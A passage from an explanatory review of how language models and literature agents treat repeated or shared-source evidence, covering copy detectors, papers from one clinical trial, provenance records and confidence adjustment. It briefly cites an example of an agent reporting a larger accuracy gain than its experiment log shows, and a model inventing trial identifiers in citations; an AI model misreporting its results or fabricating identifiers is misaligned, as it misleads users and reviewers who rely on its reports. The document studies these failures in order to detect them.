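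Gao and colleagues studied a similar side effect in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), which compared copies, model-written summaries and distinct documents. According to Shao and colleagues, statements about the documents' sources could reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points for a model near 50% confidence. The loss is much smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it affected documents that deserved full weight.

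### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model ignores information about copying, developers can instead show it only one report from each source, but this requires software that can recognise the copies. Metales and colleagues first tested the software they had used to measure copying. It caught 92% of reprints that had lost their first line, agency credit and final third, but none of 600 articles that three language models had reworded.

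They therefore built a second detector, based on the idea that rewriting changes an article's words but keeps most of its names and figures, while a separate reporter usually finds new ones. For a later article, it calculates

novelty = names, figures and quotations not in the earlier article / all names, figures and quotations in the later article.

If the later article contains ten such items and eight of them also appear in the earlier one, its novelty is 2/10, or 20%. The detector treats anything below 40% as a copy.

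| Later article | Treated as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewritten by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewritten by phi4 with invented details added | 74% |
| Written by a journalist from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The detector rarely flags independent reports as copies, but it does miss news stories built on press releases. Reporters normally add names and figures, so such a story passes as a separate source even though it repeats any error in the release. The detector also doesn't take into account what the articles claim about the names, so it can't distinguish a report that a minister confirmed something from a report that the minister denied it.

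To measure the benefit, the researchers had a language model approve or reject news claims and kept training a smaller model on the approved ones. The claims were artificial, but the researchers inserted them into real articles and ran both detectors on the text. The language model saw either all the reports of a claim or only the earliest report from each group of detected copies.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
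|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two outlets that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The figures for reprints are too favourable because the researchers had used one of the detectors to find those reprints. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem, and the reduction was just as large. Removing copies had no effect on outlets that agreed on a lie and wrote it up separately, since there was no copying to detect.

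Without the copies, phi4 accepted slightly fewer true claims and Llama accepted substantially fewer. Llama had accepted many true claims because they appeared several times. Repetition didn't justify accepting them, but a user would still notice that Llama now rejected more true claims.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro were tested only in a simulation, which used the first detector's measured error rate instead of running the detector on articles. Showing one report per group reduced their acceptance of lies from reprints by 10 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Flash improved least because it already accepted most claims after one report.

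A single missed copy can undo much of the benefit, since the gatekeeper then receives two apparently separate reports. If the second detector missed 6% of rewrites at random, it would miss at least one in 46% of sets of ten. It did so in only 3 of the researchers' 20 sets (15%), because its misses were concentrated in a few articles. Twenty sets are too few to show whether this dependence between errors would help in general.

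Requiring two separate groups of reports, with no model to judge the claim, worked badly. On the real articles, this rule rejected nearly all the lies in reprints, but it accepted 45% of the lies in rewrites with invented details and almost all of the coordinated lies. It also rejected half of the true claims, because half of them came from a single source.

In this experiment, repetition did harm mainly by making the gatekeeper more likely to approve a lie. Once a lie was approved, extra copies made little difference to whether the smaller model learned it. The smaller model learned 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it trained on each claim once.

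### Recognising one trial and still counting it twice

Two papers from one trial are harder to judge than copied news stories, because the second paper may report new results. Krishna and colleagues tested how models handle such papers, using a claim about erenumab and 13 other clinical claims. For each claim, they checked trial registrations and other records to identify which papers came from the same study.

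The erenumab claim was that the drug reduces the frequency of migraine compared with placebo in adults with episodic migraine. The researchers used it in two tasks:

1. In the recognition task, GPT-5.5 received the claim, the 2017 STRIVE paper and two possible additions, the 2021 STRIVE paper and the 2018 ARISE paper. It had to choose the one that added independent evidence. It chose ARISE in all ten calls, five with each order of the two papers.
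2. In the aggregation task, GPT-5.5 received the 2017 and 2021 STRIVE papers together, in a new call with no record of its earlier answers. It had to assess how well they supported the claim and fill in a form that included a flag for independent corroboration. It set the flag in all five calls.

The results were the same for dupilumab in asthma and for a class of diabetes drugs in kidney disease. For each claim, GPT-5.5 recognised the separate trial in 10 of 10 calls and wrongly credited the second paper from the original trial in 5 of 5. Across all three claims, it made this error in all 15 calls, but the calls repeated three questions, so the sample is only three clinical claims. Two more claims, described below, bring the number of direct tests to five.

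In 45 calls across nine claims, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 either an exact repeat of earlier evidence or no new evidence, and it never treated this as new support. It also ignored favourable trials in the wrong patients in all 15 calls that tested this. It had trouble only when a paper was new in every respect except the trial it reported.

However, the recognition prompt explained that another paper, follow-up or subgroup analysis from the same study isn't independent, while the standard aggregation prompt didn't. GPT-5.5 might have known that the papers shared a trial and still thought that a different analysis deserved the flag. The flag also doesn't measure confidence, so the experiment shows that the model miscounted the studies, but not how overconfident it became.

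Stating the rule did solve the problem for GPT-5.5. For the kidney claim, Krishna and colleagues told it either that the two papers came from one study or, more generally, that papers from one trial can add detail but not independent corroboration. Either statement reduced the wrong flags from 5 of 5 to 0 of 5, and GPT-5.5 still credited the separate trial. With the rule in the prompt, it also handled all 20 calls correctly in a further test on septic shock, including those where separate trials used very similar wording.

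The researchers also tried a more practical version of this remedy on two later claims, about early HIV treatment and immunotherapy for lung cancer. They showed the model each paper's trial identifier and told it to group the papers by trial before judging the claim. For each claim, GPT-5.5's wrong flags fell from 4 of 5 calls to 0 of 5. The model still credited the separate trial in 5 of 5 calls, so grouping did not make it discount independent evidence.

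This remedy didn't work for every model. The table shows how often each one wrongly credited the second paper from the same trial, before and after grouping:

| Model | HIV claim | Lung cancer claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Gemma3-4B | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 | 5 of 5, then 5 of 5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | No valid answers | 5 of 5, then 0 of 5 |
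| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 5, then 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, then no valid answers |

Qwen3-4B failed most clearly. It identified the separate trial in every recognition call for both claims, but kept setting the wrong flag even when given the trial identifiers and the instruction. Gemma3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B usually scored 5 of 10 on recognition, which a model could get by always picking the same letter. Llama's good result on the HIV claim is therefore weak evidence that it understood the relationship between the papers.

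Small changes to the prompt can also affect whether a model credits a separate trial. In another check on these two claims, which included a reordered version of the instructions, GPT-5.5 handled the separate trial correctly in only 14 of 20 calls and wrongly credited the same trial in 16 of 20. Neither version of the instructions included a direction to group papers by trial.

### How much models respond to independence

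*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested the same gap between recognition and use on a larger scale, with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios. In a typical scenario, messengers pass on conflicting reports about, for example, where an object is or who has it. The text identifies the original observation behind each report, and the model chooses between two answers.

The main test varied the observers' track records, the clarity of the current evidence, and whether the reports in each scenario came from one observation or separate ones. It measured the effect of independence by changing only the last of these and recording how much more often the model chose a given answer. The result is zero if the change makes no difference and 100 points if it always reverses the choice.

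Among the five models that the researchers class as proprietary, the effect was 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol, 18.3 for Grok 4.3, 26.9 for Kimi-K2.6, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70.2 for GPT-5.4. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the evidence was deliberately inconclusive and there was no correct answer. Nobody has calculated how large the effect ought to be.

Failure to recognise the reports' origins can't explain the range, because both GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol answered every direct question about those origins correctly in the main set of 300 scenarios. A better explanation is that GPT-6 Sol relied almost entirely on the observers' track records. Changing those records moved its answers by 94.3 points out of a possible 100, which left almost no room for anything else to affect them.

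A separate test supports this explanation. Zhang and colleagues changed the reports in three steps. They first repeated one report, then had a second speaker pass on the same observation, and finally gave that speaker a separate observation. The table shows how much each step changed the models' choices, in percentage points. A minus sign means the choice moved the other way.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same observation | Second speaker, separate observation |
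|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

GPT-6 Sol responded strongly to a separate observation here, so its 0.7 in the main test doesn't mean that it generally ignores independence. GPT-5.4 came closest to the desired behavior. It barely responded to repetition or to a second messenger, but often changed its answer after a second observation. Claude Opus 4.7 gave separate observations more weight than copies, but still gave copies some weight.

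These results are much better than those for reprinted news, probably because Zhang and colleagues stated where each report came from, so the models didn't have to infer it from similar wording. The models were also different, and mostly newer, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the clearer information.

The way a prompt presented the ancestry of evidence made a difference even when the facts stayed the same. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, a separate observation had about ten points more effect when the prompt restated the relevant facts as a record organised by source than when it restated them in prose. In a smaller Qwen model, adding a rule for weighing the evidence increased this effect from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

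Whether a model discounts a repeated finding depends partly on the kind of repetition. GPT-5.5 discounted exact repeats of a paper without being told to, and GPT-5.4 discounted relayed observations when their origin was clear. Models had more trouble with paraphrases and second papers from the same trial, which are the repeats a literature agent is most likely to find. Instructions helped some models, had no effect on others, and led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject claims that it would often have accepted from a single report. A developer would therefore have to test the particular model and prompt on both papers that share a trial and papers that don't, because a model that never credits corroboration would get a perfect score on a test with only shared trials.

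## Finding out which reports share a source

Grouping papers by trial stopped GPT-5.5 from double counting, but Krishna and colleagues had supplied the trial identifiers. They leave open whether a model could group the papers from ordinary publication details. A literature agent starts without a list of which papers belong together. Bara's proof rules out relying on the reports' content alone, so the agent needs other evidence of where they came from. The easiest to use is an identifier that two papers share.

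### Identifiers

Trial registration numbers, when present, make it easy to identify reports that share a source. Krishna and colleagues used a later analysis of QUEST, a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab. The analysis has its own title and PubMed number, but the registration number, NCT02414854, links it to the original trial. For data not registered as a trial, the name of the survey or cohort can serve the same purpose, as can an accession code, the identifier a repository assigns to a deposited dataset. A name may need more detail, since grouping papers by "NHANES" without the survey years would merge papers that have no participants in common.

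A matching trial number still needs some interpretation, because a pooled analysis may list five trials and a paper may quote the number of an earlier trial that it only discusses. Some trials also appear in more than one registry, with a different number in each.

The larger problem is that some papers omit the trial's registration number. *regCOVID*, a project that tracks publications from registered COVID-19 studies, relies on links between registry entries and papers. It cites an earlier study of trials completed from 2004 to 2008, in which up to 44% of the trials without a link did have a paper. Journals may enforce the rules better now, but when a paper has no number, an agent still can't tell from that whether it reports a new trial or an old one.

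Software should copy the number from the registry or the paper itself, not have a language model fill it in from memory. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the citations existed except those from one model, GLM-5.1, which mostly invented trial numbers. A real identifier can also be the wrong one. Two AI judges read the titles and abstracts of the real citations and decided that 10.6% and 15.9% of them did not support the claim.

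When there is no number to copy, software can predict which papers belong together. Smalheiser and Holt (2020), in *New improved Aggregator*, describe a tool that does this from PubMed's record of each paper, without the full text:

1. They collected pairs of papers linked to the same registration number, and pairs linked to different numbers.
2. For each pair, the software calculated how similar the two PubMed records were in several respects, such as the authors they shared.
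3. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, learned how much weight each similarity deserved and turned them into a probability that the papers came from one trial.
4. The software used these probabilities to sort papers into clusters, each meant to represent one trial.

A reader will count a trial twice if the software splits its papers between two clusters, and will miss a trial if the software puts two trials in the same cluster.

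The erenumab papers show how such a tool could go wrong. The 2021 STRIVE analysis and the 2018 ARISE paper appeared in the same journal, *Cephalalgia*, and have the same second author, Messoud Ashina. Judged on journal and leading authors, the STRIVE analysis looks more like the ARISE paper, which reports a different trial, than like the original STRIVE paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Four pairs of ondansetron duplicates had no author in common, so the tool could also miss reports that do share a source. Smalheiser and Holt had to measure accuracy on papers with registration numbers, because they used the numbers to identify the correct matches. The tool may do worse on papers without registration numbers, which are the ones it is needed for.

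### Shared mistakes

Copying can leave traces even when the copier doesn't cite the source, as with the misprinted page number that appeared in 78 reference lists. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents an algorithm based on this idea for databases and websites that list many facts and rarely disclose where they got them.

Suppose two sources are each wrong about 20% of items, and every item has 100 equally likely wrong values. If one source is a copier, it copies 80% of its items from the other and works out the remaining 20% for itself. The probabilities for a single item are then:

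| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same correct value | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same wrong value | 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004 = 0.16008 | 400 |
| Different values | 1 − 0.64 − 0.0004 = 0.3596 | 0.2 × 0.3596 = 0.0719 | 0.2 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio for copying. Agreement on a correct value is weak evidence of copying, because two fairly accurate sources will often both be right. A shared error is about 400 times more likely if one source copied the other than if they are independent, because independent sources would both have to be wrong on the same item and give the same one of 100 wrong values.

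If the items are unrelated to each other, the ratios multiply. Say two review articles each give the number of patients in the same ten trials, and we start with a 20% chance that one copied from the other:

| Same correct number | Same wrong number | Different numbers | Combined ratio | Chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.2 | 61% |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 9.6 | 70.5% |
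| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3,188 | 99.9% |

One shared mistake is stronger evidence for a common source than three disagreements are against it. Complete agreement is also some evidence of one, since independent sources this error-prone should disagree on three or four of the ten trials.

To use the ratios, we have to know which values are wrong, and to work that out we may have to know who copied. Dong and colleagues get around this by alternating between the two questions. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copy the third, with some changes. A majority vote gets three researchers wrong because the third source's mistakes have three votes. The algorithm works as follows:

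1. It estimates the probability of copying for every pair, before deciding which values are true. Each pair among the third, fourth and fifth sources gets 0.99. The first and second sources, which agree on three researchers, get 0.87.
2. It recounts the votes, reducing a source's vote according to the probability that it copied the value. For one researcher, three votes for the wrong employer shrink to 1.24 and two votes for the right one shrink to 1.3, so the right one wins.
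3. It recalculates the probabilities of copying using the new answers. The first two sources now share only correct values, so their probability falls to 0.18, and the right employer's count rises to 1.85.
4. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

This gets four of the five researchers right. A version that also estimates each source's accuracy and gives more weight to accurate sources gets all five right. Accuracy can also indicate which source copied from the other. If the values two sources share are much more or much less accurate than one source's other values, that source is probably the copier.

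Dong and colleagues tested their methods on listings from 877 online bookstores, checking the resulting author lists for 100 books against the covers. A simple majority vote was right for 71 books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and allowing for the bookstores' accuracy as well raised it to 87. Allowing for accuracy alone gave 79. In simulations with no copiers, the basic copying model did as well as a simple vote, so it didn't make the results worse by discounting independent agreement. The researchers had no list of which bookstores had really copied, so the test shows that the copying estimates were useful but not how often they were right about a particular pair.

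The 400 depends heavily on there being many equally likely mistakes. Let m be the chance that two independent sources, both wrong about an item, give the same wrong value. The ratio for a shared error, with ε for the error rate and c for the share of items copied, is

c / (ε × m) + (1 − c).

With 100 equally likely wrong values, m is 0.01 and the ratio is about 400. But when pairs of language models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, which raises m to 0.6 and lowers the ratio to about 7. Anyone who kept using 400 would conclude that unrelated models had copied each other because they shared a few popular misconceptions. Giving their agreement less weight would be justified, since the models do tend to err together, but copying would be the wrong explanation. Dong and colleagues offer versions in which a common mistake counts for less. For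 a yes-or-no claim there is only one wrong answer, so m is 1 and the ratio is 4.2.

Copiers can also escape detection by varying their other entries. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 liars who all copied everything from the same liar couldn't overturn a single true value. When they copied only half of their other entries and filled in the rest at random, six liars were enough to overturn one.

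Even at its best, the method detects only copied statements, and two papers can share data without either copying the other's text. If the patients on erenumab in STRIVE happened to be healthier from the start, both STRIVE papers would report the data correctly but share the resulting error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Following a claim back to its trials

A *provenance record* is a stored account of where a report's content came from and what was done to it. Keeping one from the start removes most of the work of finding out which reports share a source.

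Imagine a diagram with an arrow from each item to everything made from it. Arrows run from the STRIVE trial to its two papers and from the ARISE trial to its one. A review article draws on the 2017 and 2018 papers. An agent then writes one note on the 2021 paper and another on the review, and bases its final claim on both notes. To find the underlying sources, start at the trials and work forwards, giving each report the combined set of everything it draws on:

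| Report | Made from | Underlying sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | STRIVE trial | STRIVE |
| 2021 paper | STRIVE trial | STRIVE |
| 2018 paper | ARISE trial | ARISE |
| Review article | 2017 and 2018 papers | STRIVE, ARISE |
| Agent's first note | 2021 paper | STRIVE |
| Agent's second note | Review article | STRIVE, ARISE |
| Final claim | Both notes | STRIVE, ARISE |

The final claim rests on six reports but only two trials. The trials are counted as a set, which lists each member once, so further summaries of the same papers would leave the count at two. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also defines the evidence in a series of reports as a set.

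He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, use such sets to test for independence. Two reports are independent only if both have at least one recognised source and their sets don't overlap. A report of unknown origin therefore can't count as independent corroboration, which is a sensible precaution. But the test gives only a yes or a no. The agent's two notes fail it because both include STRIVE, and an aggregator that dropped the second note for that reason would lose ARISE. It is safer to keep the sets and look at what each report adds.

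The diagram is only as good as the information saved at each stage of the agent's work. At a minimum, that would be:

| Stage | What to store |
|---|---|
| Search | The index and query, and each paper's DOI, trial number or dataset name with its years |
| Rank | Which records the software merged as duplicates, and on what grounds |
| Read | The version of the paper, and the page or passage behind each finding |
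| Summarise | Links from each finding to those passages, and the model and any earlier notes used |
| Combine | The findings for and against each claim, with their combined set of underlying sources |

The record should also include an agent's own notes. In the memory experiments where a system saved one wrong claim six times, links to the original would have shown that the copies all came from one source. In He and Yu's design, an agent never overwrites an old entry. It may store a model's guess as a hypothesis but may never refile it as an observation. In their test of 24 hand-written cases, the design blocked all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones, whereas a rule that used only source labels let through 18 of the 19 unsafe statements. The test checked whether the software follows its rules and did not involve a language model. The rules govern what an agent may assert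 about itself and its user, so scientific claims would need different ones.

### PROV and the systems built on it

PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, is already a common format for such records. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes its three basic classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). In the erenumab example, the 2017 paper is an entity, writing the note is an activity, and the language model is an agent.

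Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, object that a record of this kind shows what a system ran, but not which evidence supports which claim. A log might show that an agent opened 20 papers and wrote a report, but not which paper supports the third sentence. PROV allows extensions, though, and one remedy is to treat each claim as an item with its own links. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports that a method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows a smaller gain. If each claim has a link to the log, a reviewer can list all the contradicted claims without reading everything the model wrote.

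The links also need labels to show how each source affected a claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evidence that supports a conclusion from anything that merely influenced it, such as a false note in the agent's memory. If the record lists every page the agent opened as a source for every claim, all the claims will seem to share sources. If it lists only the pages the agent cites, it will omit uncited material that shaped the answer.

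Several recent systems record part of the chain. *VeriGraph* (2026) links each number in a data-analysis report to the computation that produced it. *PaperTrail* (2026) extracts claims and evidence from papers in advance and matches them to the claims in a model's answer. When a retrieved passage cites another paper for an idea, *SurveyGen-I* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the citation is worth tracing and, if so, fetches the original paper's abstract. This could prevent some of the distortions Greenberg found, in which authors relied on reviews that had no data.

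Most of these chains trace a claim only as far as the paper. SCEPTER, the system in *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026), stores the PubMed number, title, year, journal and study design behind every claim. When it merges duplicate claims, it keeps all the supporting papers, so that a recommendation can reflect "multiple independent sources". Two papers would count as independent even if both reported on STRIVE. *EviSearch* (2026) extracts figures from clinical trial papers and counts a value as corroborated if a separate reading of the cited page reproduces it, which checks only that the value was extracted correctly.

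### How accurate the records are

The available measurements cover only parts of the chain. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, passed claims through five agents in a row, each of which had to return the claim with its source, evidence, support status and history. They used five small open models. When all five agents ran on the same model, between 84.3% and 93.6% of the records were complete, depending on the stage. Each figure compares an agent's output with what that agent received. If failures at different stages were unrelated, only about 60% of claims would keep a complete record through the whole chain.

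Models don't need to copy these fields, because ordinary software can carry the record from stage to stage while the model supplies only the new links. The records did help preserve the meaning of claims. After five stages, 97% of claims still had their original meaning, compared with 63% when the agents passed on plain text.

Reconstructing a missing link between a claim and its source is harder. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to the results they were supposed to come from. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable claims (36%), and in all 19 the text gave the wrong source. Of the 52 claims that both the model and a simple rule-based checker accepted, 51 were traceable. But together they accepted only a little over half of the traceable claims, leaving the rest for a person to check.

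Neither study tested whether a system can discover that two papers share a trial. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain. Their collection isn't exhaustive, so they may have missed one.

An aggregator also has to use the record. Huang and colleagues trained two small models on invented reports with explicit links to the reports they repeated. With ordinary training, eight repetitions of one observation shifted Qwen3-4B's answer about as much as a move from 50% to 73% confidence. After training that penalised such shifts, the change was equivalent to a move from 50% to 52%, and the model still responded to new observations. The links in this experiment were always correct, and Huang and colleagues treat finding them as a separate problem.

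### Shared sources that a record misses

Two reports with no sources in common can still be wrong for the same reason. With the contaminated swabs, a record of only the crime scenes would have shown 40 separate sources, but one that included the swab manufacturer would have exposed the connection. Investigators can also add instruments, laboratories, questionnaires and recruitment methods to the diagram, but only if they think of them.

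Records can also be false. Bara points out that people who gain from appearing independent have a reason to hide or invent their reports' origins, and the duplicate ondansetron reports didn't make their origins clear. Digital signatures and tamper-evident logs help show who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since, but Wang and colleagues found few systems that report using them. A signed, unaltered entry can still be wrong, because the person who signed it may have been mistaken or lying.

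A language model's training is also a source, but the record normally leaves it out. Suppose an agent gives a model only the ARISE paper, but the model learned about STRIVE in training. The record will list only ARISE, although STRIVE may have influenced the summary. Adding "training data" as a source of every report the model writes would create a different problem, because any two of its reports would then overlap and could never be independent under He and Yu's test. It would be more useful to know how much the model relied on its training for this particular claim, but the diagram can't show that.

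Researchers can recover some of the missing history from outside. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) reconstructs how datasets used in the later stages of model training were derived from one another. It relies on documented links between datasets, because comparing their text fails once someone has rewritten or expanded the examples. This can show that two models learned from related material, but not which of their answers that material affected.

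### Who would have to supply the information

Comparing pairs of reports takes little computing. Dong and colleagues compared about 385,000 pairs of bookstores in roughly three minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, and an agent that keeps 25 papers has only 300 pairs to compare. Reliable information is harder to get, and different people hold different pieces of it.

Investigators know which trial their patients came from and could easily state it in the abstract, along with any overlap with their earlier papers. Journals could refuse papers that leave this out. For older papers, someone has to link the reports afterwards, and doing this once in a shared index would save every reader and agent from repeating the work. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* calls for identifying and grouping all the publications from each trial. It notes that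 PubMed already links papers to their corrections, retractions and commentaries. In doubtful cases, a person would still need to write to the investigators, as Cochrane's reviewers do.

Developers of literature agents could use such an index straight away. A system like SCEPTER already stores each paper's PubMed number, so adding the trial would take one more field and a lookup. Only the agent's developer can supply the links from claims to passages, and only the model's developer has the full list of training data. Some of this information is confidential. Bara suggests that parties might one day prove that their sources don't overlap without revealing them, but he leaves the method as an open problem.

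## Adjusting confidence for shared sources

Suppose an agent finds six papers that say a drug works, three from each of two trials. Each paper is right 65% of the time, the trials are independent of each other, and the agent starts out 50% confident. If it counts all six papers as independent evidence, it will be 97.6% confident. If it counts each trial once, it will be 77.5% confident. The correct confidence depends on how strongly papers from the same trial tend to be wrong together, and Shao and colleagues have a model that calculates this confidence exactly.

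In their model, each source forms one reading of the truth, and each of its reports repeats that reading except for random mistakes of its own. Take a correlation of 0.3 between papers from the same trial. The trial's reading is then right 74.9% of the time, and each paper departs from it 19.9% of the time, which together make a single paper right 65% of the time. The probability that all three papers from one trial are favourable is

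0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387 if the drug works, and

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135 if it doesn't.

The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. One independent paper has a ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, and three would have 1.857³, or 6.4. Since 1.857 to the power of 1.702 is 2.87, the three papers are worth 1.702 independent ones. The two trials are independent, so their weights add up:

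| Correlation within a trial | Weight of one trial's three papers | Weight of all six | Odds that the drug works | Right confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 41 to 1 | 97.6% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 3.404 | 8.23 to 1 | 89.2% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 2.548 | 4.84 to 1 | 82.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3.45 to 1 | 77.5% |

Counting everything is right only in the top row, and counting each trial once is right only in the bottom row. At a correlation of 0.3, counting once is further off, at 12 points too low versus 8 points too high for counting everything. At 0.6, counting everything is further off, at 15 points too high versus 5 points too low for counting once. The simpler formula for the effective number of reports gives 91.1% and 84.4% for the two middle rows.

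### Two ways to count a source once

Papers from one trial don't always agree. If two are favourable and one isn't, the unfavourable paper cancels one of the favourable ones in this model, and the trial counts as exactly one favourable paper at any correlation below 1. A rule that counts only the earliest paper from each trial will pick the unfavourable one a third of the time, and will then count the trial as unfavourable. A rule that counts the majority result of each trial's papers as one report avoids this.

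Shao and colleagues calculated the error of each rule over every possible pattern of six reports, with starting probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The table converts their results into a typical distance from the right answer, in percentage points (the square root of the average squared error):

| Correlation within a source | Count every report | Keep the earliest report | Take each source's majority |
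|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rule does better than keeping the earliest report at every level of dependence except complete dependence, where they tie. Its worst case is also the least bad of the three rules, so it looks like the best default for an aggregator that knows which reports share a source but not how dependent they are. This conclusion applies only to two sources with three reports each, all equally reliable.

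### Four models and one instruction

A developer might tell a language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 artificial cases, 744 at each of the four levels of dependence. Each case had a hidden yes-or-no fact and six reports from two sources. The prompt stated how the reports had arisen, which ones shared a source, how reliable they were and how strongly they were correlated. Every case therefore had one correct probability, and the models had enough information to calculate it.

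Four models answered each case with and without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. This is the more costly way of counting once. The table shows the typical distance of their answers from the correct probability, again in percentage points, when reports from one source were independent and when they were copies:

| Model | Independent, no instruction | Independent, with instruction | Copies, no instruction | Copies, with instruction |
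|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28.1 | 25.5 | 17.1 | 16.2 |

Without the instruction, Opus and Sol gave the correct probability to within a tenth of a percentage point in all but three of their 5,952 answers. With it, they followed the rule to the same precision in every case, so their answers had the rule's full error. Their accuracy fell most when the reports were independent, less at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, and not at all when the reports were copies.

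Haiku needed the instruction when the reports were copies. Without it, Haiku counted three copies as about 2.9 independent reports, and following the rule removed most of that error. At correlations of 0 and 0.3, however, the instruction made Haiku's answers worse, because discarding useful evidence caused more error than Haiku's overcounting had. The instruction began to help somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

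Luna barely followed the instruction. When the reports were independent, it matched the rule's answer in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the starting probability, which Luna often repeated regardless of the reports. The instruction still moved Luna's answers at this level closer to the truth, because it made Luna repeat the starting probability less often. At the other three levels, Luna's gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

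Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, in which they told the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped much less than the instruction where help was needed. With copies, it reduced Haiku's average squared error by 0.003, while the instruction reduced it by 0.030. Grouping the reports under source headings, with no instruction, made little difference on average.

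Real literature doesn't state the correlation between its sources. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the prompt described the dependence in words but left out the exact figures. Opus gave the fully informed answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had given it in all 998 when they had the figures. The models couldn't have known the exact answer without those figures, so the drop isn't a failure of reasoning, but the near-perfect scores above probably won't carry over to ordinary use.

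### Obeying a rule and gaining from it

A developer who tests only whether a model follows the rule would rank Opus and Sol first, Haiku next and Luna last. For independent reports, ranking the models by how much the rule helps them reverses that order. Obedience measures how close a model's answer is to the rule's, but the developer wants to know whether the model has moved closer to the right answer, and that depends on where it started. A model that started with no error can only become less accurate by following a rule that has some.

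Outside an artificial test, nobody knows the right probability, but a developer can still measure the gain on claims whose truth has since become known. The developer asks the model about each claim twice, once with the instruction and once without. For each answer, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim was true, 0 if it wasn't) and square it. The average of these squares is called the *Brier score*, and lower is better. The gain is the score without the instruction minus the score with it.

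For example, say the evidence for a set of claims warrants 80% confidence, so 80% of them are true. The model says 95% without the instruction and 75% with it. The two scores are

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825 and

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.75² = 0.1625,

a gain of 0.02. The squared distances from the right answer, 0.15² and 0.05², also differ by 0.02. This always works out, because each score is the squared distance plus an unavoidable part (0.16 here) that comes from the uncertainty of the claims themselves. That part is the same with either prompt, so it drops out of the subtraction.

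The method needs a fair number of labelled claims because single outcomes are noisy. In this example, the developer would need about 250 to bring the margin of error on the gain down to the size of the gain itself. The claims also have to resemble those the agent will handle, since a set of only reprinted news would favour counting once, while a set of separate trials would favour counting everything. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the test whenever the model or the prompt changes, and using the instruction only if the gain is clearly large enough to justify its running cost.

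### Combining estimates when the dependence is unknown

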